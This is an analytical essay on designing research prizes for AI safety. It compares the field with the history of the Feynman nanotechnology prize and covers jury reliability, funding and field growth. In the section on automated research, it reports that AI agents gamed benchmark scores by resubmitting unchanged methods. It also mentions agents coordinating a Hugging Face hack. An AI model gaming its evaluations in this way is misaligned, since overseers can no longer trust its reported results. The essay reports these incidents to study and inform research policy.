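Where no score exists, a prize depends on experts recognising good work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often experts agree. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

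Before discussion, two researchers who compared the same pair of proposals agreed on the better one 53 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. After discussion, they agreed 49 per cent of the time. Agreement reached 68 per cent only in comparisons where the researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, which were fewer than one in five. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs where a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. They estimated that other researchers agreed 77 per cent of the time on the final set of 92 pairs.

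A jury as unreliable as the first set of ratings would pick winners almost at random. Entrants would have little reason to improve a good proposal and even less to attempt a difficult one. A jury that ruled only when confident would be more reliable but would leave most entries undecided.

Prize juries should do better than the researchers who rated proposals for *TASTE*. A reader on LessWrong calculated that those researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, which the published schedule supports, and they rated some proposals outside their specialities. Prize juries often see finished work, which is easier to assess than a plan, and can take much longer over it. But contests such as the AI Alignment Prize and ARC's first contest paid for ideas, and nobody seems to have tested a safety prize's jury in a comparable way.

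AI judges would not solve the problem yet. The best model in the study, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, and most others did no better than chance. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it. In a contest, that bias would favour entries that stuck closely to the organisers' brief over ones that found a better problem.

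### Measurable research is becoming cheap

Paying people to work on well-specified problems makes less sense if machines can do the work for much less. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten such problems, including deception, sycophancy, and "jailbreaks" that trick a model into helping with something harmful. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tested it on a small model, looked at the benchmark scores, and tried again.

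Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods devised by AI agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. These methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and worked on larger models. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

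The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents were still much cheaper. The humans earned $150 an hour, while each agent cost about $4 an hour. A full run with five agents would cost about $960, excluding the hardware for training, so one of SafeBench's $50,000 prizes would pay for about fifty runs. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier paper by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used similar agents to study how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. That project cost about $18,000 for 800 hours of work, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

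If a company can get a result for $1,000 by running AI agents, a large prize for that result mostly rewards whoever runs them first, even if the sponsor doesn't care who or what produces it. The money would probably do more good where no benchmark exists. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that people already know how to measure, and suggest that humans should choose or build the benchmarks.

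Cheap agents would also make contests harder to run. The agents in this study produced 1,601 methods, and a juror who spent ten minutes on each would need 267 hours. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating on 39 of the methods, mostly by resubmitting something unchanged to get a better score by chance. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of three similar projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, also describes brazen cheating and warns that the scores agents try to raise often fail to capture the purpose of the original task. Human contestants are also tempted to cheat, but an agent can do it hundreds of times in a weekend.

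### Juries that favour their own approach

Expert jurors usually have strong views about which research is promising. In the *TASTE* discussions, 23 per cent of disagreements came from different beliefs about matters such as how well a technique would work, and another 21 per cent came from different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. More careful reading would not settle these disagreements, so the winner would depend partly on who was on the jury.

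Safety researchers disagree about what counts as safety research. Scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them, is one of three areas that supplied the human-written proposals behind *TASTE*. Ren and colleagues argue that much of this work really improves general capability, and that it has attracted little interest outside a circle of researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A jury from either side could honestly apply its own standards and reject the other's best work, even if no juror had the kind of personal interest in the result that Merkle had in 1993.

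A larger jury helps only if its members make different mistakes, and jurors with the same training could all make the same one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) warns that research on hard-to-check questions will contain errors nobody notices, whether people or AI systems do it. It adds that human researchers share systematic biases, so several studies that agree may all be wrong for the same reason.

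Sponsors can recruit jurors from rival schools of thought, publish their criteria, and use objective tests where possible. They can also be open about their preferences. Foresight told entrants in 1993 that it favoured work leading towards an assembler, and a chemist who thought assemblers were a bad idea could ignore the prize. An openly partisan prize does little damage when researchers have other sources of money. It becomes a problem when one group of funders controls most of the money or when people treat the prize's winners as the choice of the whole field. A grant committee drawn from the same group would have the same biases, and would apply them before the applicant could show that the idea worked.

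### Fame and secrecy

Busy readers may treat a prize's list of winners as a guide to what matters. In well-known fields, recognition can draw some attention away from researchers doing work related to the winner's, though it seems to help them in obscure fields. AI agents could concentrate attention further. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods they proposed used the same published technique, because the agents mostly followed the leading approach in the literature. If a prize made one technique much better known, agents might try it thousands of times and neglect the alternatives.

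Sponsors can spread recognition by giving many smaller awards, as ARC did with its 32 prizes, or hide entrants' names from the jury. They can also pay for originality. Chen and colleagues ran two extra agents that could test only methods an AI judge considered novel. The agents' methods matched or beat the usual ones on the target benchmarks, but in a broader test of behaviour one did much better and the other did worse. Funders who choose people by track record may concentrate attention even more than an open contest, though nobody seems to have measured this in AI safety.

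Contests also give entrants a reason to keep quiet until the deadline. SafeBench was open for 11 months, which is a long time to withhold a useful idea in AI research. When Chen and colleagues prevented five agents that were working on sycophancy from reading one another's results, the share of the safety gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. This is only suggestive evidence that secrecy hinders research, because it comes from a single run in which the agents were partners rather than rivals.

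Secrecy among contestants is fairly easy to reduce. The AI Alignment Prize required entrants to publish their work online, so other people could build on it before judging. A sponsor can also hold shorter rounds and publish the best entries after each one, or pay the first person to report a result. Researchers outside contests keep secrets too, because they want to publish first or because their employers sell AI products.

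### Grants, jobs and conference reviewing

Grants and salaries, the usual alternatives to prizes, also influence what researchers work on. They are closer to the fixed pay that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend for work that is hard to measure, but few grants are really fixed, since researchers have to show results to get another one. Funders also choose the subjects. In one call for projects on testing AI capabilities, Open Philanthropy named the challenges it wanted people to work on and expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million. The smallest of these grants would be nearly as large as SafeBench's whole prize fund.

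Academic careers depend heavily on publications and citations, which have biases of their own. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) measured a paper's quality by how quickly it gathers citations, and noted that this favours practical improvements that many other papers can use. Conference reviewers, like prize juries, struggle to judge work that is hard to check, and a paper that raises a benchmark score gives them something definite to approve.

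A new prize should therefore be compared with the grants, jobs and reviewing that researchers already face. A prize for the same measurable work that these reward will add to the existing bias, but a prize for neglected work could reduce it, even if the jury is unreliable. The effect might be small. Suppose, in the earlier example, grants and jobs already pay an average of $90,000 for solving the first problem and $30,000 for solving the second. A $10,000 prize for the second problem alone would add an average of $3,000, lowering the ratio from 3 to about 2.7. The sponsor would have to offer $200,000 to make the average rewards equal.

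## Does the nanotechnology case carry over to AI safety?

In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked for lessons about AI in the histories of eight young fields for *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*. He chose the fields partly because good histories were available and partly because they seemed similar to research on the risks of advanced AI as it stood in mid-2016. Molecular manufacturing, the nanotechnology case, grew especially slowly, as did cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them later.

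Muehlhauser thought advocates of molecular manufacturing and of AI safety might have made the same mistakes by writing for a popular audience before they had done much technical work and by dismissing scientists in the nearest established field. For molecular manufacturing, that field was chemistry. Many chemists resented seeing an idea with little scientific support get more attention than their own research, and some believed, wrongly, that the attention had brought in a lot of money. Chemists kept the advocates at a distance, which cut molecular manufacturing off from its most natural recruits.

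If this is right, the Feynman Prize started at a disadvantage. Foresight gave the first award seven years after *Engines of Creation*, when many of the chemists it hoped to win over were already annoyed. A prize might do better where researchers in related fields are friendlier.

But Muehlhauser wrote that he was "very uncertain" whether these mistakes had much effect. He had studied molecular manufacturing much less thoroughly than bioethics, his main case, and he accepted that doubts about feasibility might fully explain the field's slow growth. His examples of organised exclusion, such as cryobiologists changing a society's bylaws to keep cryonicists out, come from a cryonicist's account of cryonics. The evidence of exclusion in nanotechnology is weaker, although Stanley Williams's efforts to distance himself from Drexler fit the pattern.

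Other cases in the same study count against the theory, because they show that popular writing and hostility from neighbouring fields do not always stop a field from growing. Bioethicists annoyed doctors at least as much as Drexler annoyed chemists, but they still took over medical ethics, because doctors had neglected the subject and government commissions needed experts. Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* reached a mass audience through *Reader's Digest* in 1945, early in the growth of neoliberalism, which went on to great success.

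Molecular manufacturing probably progressed slowly more because it was difficult than because Drexler and chemists were on poor terms. Few laboratories could have tested Musgrave's tool in 1993 even if chemists had admired Drexler. Better relations might still have helped a little, since Freitas's discussions with Philip Moriarty led to the British diamond project.

Muehlhauser also got a date wrong when he wrote that President Bush created the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2003 and that the government largely excluded Drexler from it. According to the initiative's own history, President Clinton launched it, and Bush signed the 2003 law that recognised it. The date matters because the broad definition of nanotechnology was already in use before Smalley first attacked assemblers in print in 2001. On the day of Clinton's announcement in January 2000, Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia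 joins national charge into 21st century nanotechnology revolution* described nanotechnology as work on structures of 1 to 100 nanometres. The public quarrel between Drexler and Smalley therefore cannot explain why the government defined the field so broadly, though chemists' earlier irritation might have contributed.

The resemblance that Muehlhauser saw in 2016 has also weakened since then, most obviously in funding.

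### Who pays, and how much

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and is still by far the largest funder of AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

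Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much the main philanthropic funders give. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because the *Bulletin* also counts a fund for other catastrophic risks.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
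| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |
| Total | About $566 million | About $1.85 billion |

These totals are rough because they count some money twice when funders give to one another, and because the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. They also leave out what governments and AI companies spend on their own research. Even so, philanthropists probably expect to spend more on AI safety in 2026 than the $1.45 billion that the US government requested for all of nanotechnology.

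Coefficient, AI safety's largest funder, has supported the field for about a decade and accepts its central concern. Molecular manufacturing never had a funder like that. The government funded nanotechnology according to its own priorities, and the people who wanted assemblers relied on a few donors.

Relying on one source of funding is risky in either field. Bergeson and Hutton's *NNCO Releases NNI Supplement to President Biden’s 2025 Budget* reports a request of more than $2.2 billion for nanotechnology in 2025, and the 2026 request was about a third lower. More than half of the philanthropic money expected for AI safety in 2026 comes through Coefficient, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also funding almost half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round.

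All this money makes a small prize much less important than it was in 1993. SafeBench's $250,000 would be less than 0.02 per cent of the 2026 total. A sponsor who wants a prize to stand out now has to offer a lot more money or honour something the large funders neglect. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has chosen to offer more money, with a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI laboratories. These inspections would look for security problems before the companies release their models. Because the prize rewards an action, it would steer companies more than researchers.

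### How many people, and where they work

Hardly anybody worked on mechanosynthesis or DNA nanotechnology when Foresight gave its first prizes. AI safety was about as small when it first appeared at machine-learning conferences, but it has grown much faster. About 400 people worked on it full-time in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, according to rough estimates. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and the rest worked on subjects such as policy.

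Conference papers show the growth more clearly. In 2019 the three leading machine-learning conferences accepted nine papers on AI safety, 0.3 per cent of the total. In 2026 the first two of the three accepted 999, or 8.3 per cent. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects is fuzzy, but the increase is far too large to come from sorting errors.

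Most of this work now comes from outside the organisations that built the field. Five of the nine papers in 2019 were linked to a recognised safety organisation, company or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Machine-learning researchers seem to have taken up safety in a way that chemists never took up molecular manufacturing. But some of them may be relabelling work they would have done anyway, as many scientists did once the government started paying for nanotechnology.

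People now seem scarcer than money in AI safety. Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A prize could help by drawing in capable people from other fields, but one that only adds to the income of established safety researchers would change very little.

### Whether experts accept the central problem

Drexler had to convince chemists that an assembler could exist, and he seems to have persuaded few of them. In surveys, AI researchers are more divided over whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

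For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. When asked for their single greatest worry, only 3 per cent named existential risk and 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use came first, at 11 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues saw these results as a corrective to the attention that extreme risks receive. But the 3 per cent excludes any researcher who ranked extinction second, so it is a poor measure of how many take the risk seriously.

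In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts about this more directly. Of these, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent thought people generally overstated those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Many were unfamiliar with basic ideas in AI safety. For example, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This is the theory that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

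The two surveys suggest that AI safety was more widely accepted among experts in 2024 than molecular manufacturing ever was among chemists. Neither is a reliable guide to opinion in late 2026, though. The larger one used answers from about 4 per cent of the people it invited and the smaller one from 10 per cent, and AI has advanced a great deal since both.

AI safety also depends less than Drexler's project did on researchers agreeing with its larger claims. A researcher who doesn't believe that AI threatens human survival can study why models deceive their users, and the results may be useful to someone who does. By contrast, Landman's gold wire was interesting physics but did little to help anyone trying to build an assembler.

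AI safety has also attracted popular attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that a resignation post in which Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, accused leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" had drawn more than 110 million views. Such attention could cause the kind of resentment that Muehlhauser described. But Coxon had worked at two of the leading AI companies, whereas Drexler wrote about chemistry as an outsider. The field also already had thousands of technical papers, so critics would find it harder to say that the publicity came before the science.

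### Whether anyone can check progress

A working assembler would be easy to recognise, and the rules of the Grand Prize describe its two main parts precisely, but getting close to building one has proved difficult. AI safety researchers can make progress on individual problems much more easily, but would find it much harder to know when they had solved the whole problem. They can test a new training method on a small model within hours, but a model that passes every test might still behave badly in a situation nobody thought to try.

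Failures in AI safety can be very visible. Coefficient mentions a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that OpenAI's agents coordinated over several days. Researchers can investigate an incident like this, whereas Drexler's supporters had no failures to study because nobody had built a machine that could go wrong. A prize for discovering or explaining real failures would therefore be easier to judge than a prize for making AI safe.

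The Feynman Prize is a poor guide to the effects of rewarding measurable work in AI safety. Its annual awards mostly went to research that a committee admired, so researchers had no score to maximize. Nobody has come close enough to winning the Grand Prize to show how pursuing it would affect research. The studies of safety benchmarks provide better evidence on how rewarding measurable work can distort research.

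### Who decides what the name means

The US government adopted the word "nanotechnology" for almost any work at the nanoscale, and molecular manufacturing became a tiny part of the subject. Something similar could happen to "AI safety" if a new funder with different priorities outspent the existing ones.

The best-known dispute is in Britain, where the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

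Critics did not accept this. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported fears that the government was turning from safety to national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was among those who objected.

The change hurt people who worry about bias the most, while researchers who worry about losing control of AI kept their place. Ten days later, a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025) warned of risks from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The renamed institute also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million with several other backers, according to Manifund. Drexler was in a much worse position after 2000, because the government's programme had no comparable fund for building an assembler.

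*A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field posted on LessWrong, argues that the word "safety" is disappearing from the names of its institutions. The American AI Safety Institute, for example, has become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Open Philanthropy's change of name, which the history also cites, is a weak example because the old name never included the word. Schmidt Sciences is a better example because it now calls its AI safety programme "Science of Trustworthy AI".

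The OpenAI Foundation is probably the funder to watch. It groups its work under "AI resilience", which covers model safety, biological and cyber threats, and the effects of AI on young people. If its spending overtook Coefficient's, researchers might start describing their work as AI resilience. That has not happened yet. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

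A prize's rules offer only limited protection against this kind of change. After 1999, Foresight's rules still named molecular manufacturing as the goal, but the committee increasingly chose work that had little to do with it. A sponsor who wants to keep a particular goal has to choose judges who share it.

### Designing a prize for AI safety

The Feynman Prize can suggest ideas for a safety prize, but it is only one case, from a field that differed from AI safety in money, expert opinion and the kind of progress that was possible. Studies of many prizes, and of safety contests, are a firmer basis for designing one.

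| Choice | What seems best | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Specialists who may abstain and who declare their connections | Evidence for abstaining, analogy for the rest |
| Newcomers or established figures | Newcomers | Evidence from other sciences |
| How narrow the goal is | A specific problem that entrants could plausibly solve | Evidence from earlier contests |
| One approach or several | Several | Mostly analogy |
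| Comparison group | Choose by lottery among suitable topics or entrants | Evidence for the method, though no safety prize seems to have tried it |

In the *TASTE* experiment, safety researchers who compared the same two proposals agreed barely more often than chance unless they felt confident. Jurors should therefore be free to say that they cannot tell, and sponsors should be willing to withhold some of the prize money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did something like this in 2026, when it asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The organisations could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, but they had no veto.

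The case for strict rules on conflicts of interest rests on analogy. Merkle's role in the 1993 award made the award less convincing as an independent endorsement, but there is no evidence that his role damaged the prize. The case for separate juries for rival schools of thought also rests on analogy, and such juries can produce unexpected results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund split its main 2026 round into three tracks and expected to give $2 million to $4 million through the one called Freedom. It recommended $31 million through that track, more than through the other two combined.

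The studies of Howard Hughes appointments suggest that recognition does more for obscure subjects and for scientists with relatively low status. This is good evidence for honouring newcomers, although it concerns citations in biomedicine and not what people chose to work on. An analogy from Muehlhauser also supports honouring newcomers. He describes a programme that supported economics students through law degrees and helped to establish the economic study of law. Of its 33 fellows, 16 went on to academic jobs.

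A prize may not be the best way to reach newcomers, however. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,200. Its fastest grants take about 15 minutes to apply for and five days to decide. A student would probably prefer one of these to an uncertain chance of winning $5,000, especially because the grant is paid before the work is done. A prize for newcomers should therefore offer something a small grant does not, such as publicity, an introduction to employers or enough money for another year of research.

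ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge and the farm-machinery contests are fairly good evidence that a specific, achievable goal can get people to do new work. The unclaimed Feynman Grand Prize suggests that goals that are too distant may not work, but a single contest is limited evidence.

A prize can have a specific goal that is hard to measure. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on making AI systems accept correction from people, and it had given $75,000 in prizes for existing research by the end of September 2026. Much like Foresight in 1993, it is a small sponsor that chose a subject it thinks others neglect and asks experts to judge the results. The fund also gives grants, so researchers can be paid before they finish their work on corrigibility.

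In 1980 Michael Horowitz warned American donors to conservative legal causes against choosing goals because they are easy to count. He said they were wasting money on easily measured activities, such as filing arguments in other people's court cases. Many donors changed their strategy, and the law firms they backed later did much better. But the donors changed several other things at the same time, so this case supports the multitask model only by analogy.

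The political scientist Steven Teles concluded from the same history that successful donors fund a range of projects and learn from the results. This approach makes sense for AI safety, where experts disagree about which methods will work, but the comparison with legal campaigning is loose. Some direct evidence suggests that attention is uneven. Of the safety papers at the three conferences from 2019 to 2026, 657 were about interpretability and only 9 were about control, which means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it is misaligned. Researchers may be publishing work on control elsewhere, so a sponsor should ask specialists what is missing before funding control because of its low count.

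Spreading awards also makes their influence harder to judge, as it did with Foresight's. A sponsor can avoid this by writing down in advance what it expects each award to change.

A safety prize could adapt the Royal Agricultural Society's rotating categories by announcing four neglected problems and drawing one by lot each year. The other three would serve as a comparison group. If the prize works, more newcomers should publish on the chosen problem than on the others. The sponsor would have to accept that its favourite problem might not be drawn for years.

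A lottery among entrants would instead test whether winning helps people stay in the field. The website grantmaking.ai recently received 581 applications for $1 million. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and it funded 33. Suppose it had chosen the 33 by lottery from the 91, and half of the other 58 were still working on AI safety two years later. A study would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if at least about 80 per cent of the winners were still doing so. Combining five rounds of the same size would lower that threshold to about 64 per cent.

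Even then, some losers would find money elsewhere. Lightcone Commons, another funding programme, imports applications from grantmaking.ai, so winners and losers might end up with similar support. That would make a prize look less effective than it was. This is more likely now than in 1993, when a student who didn't win the Feynman Prize had few other places to apply.
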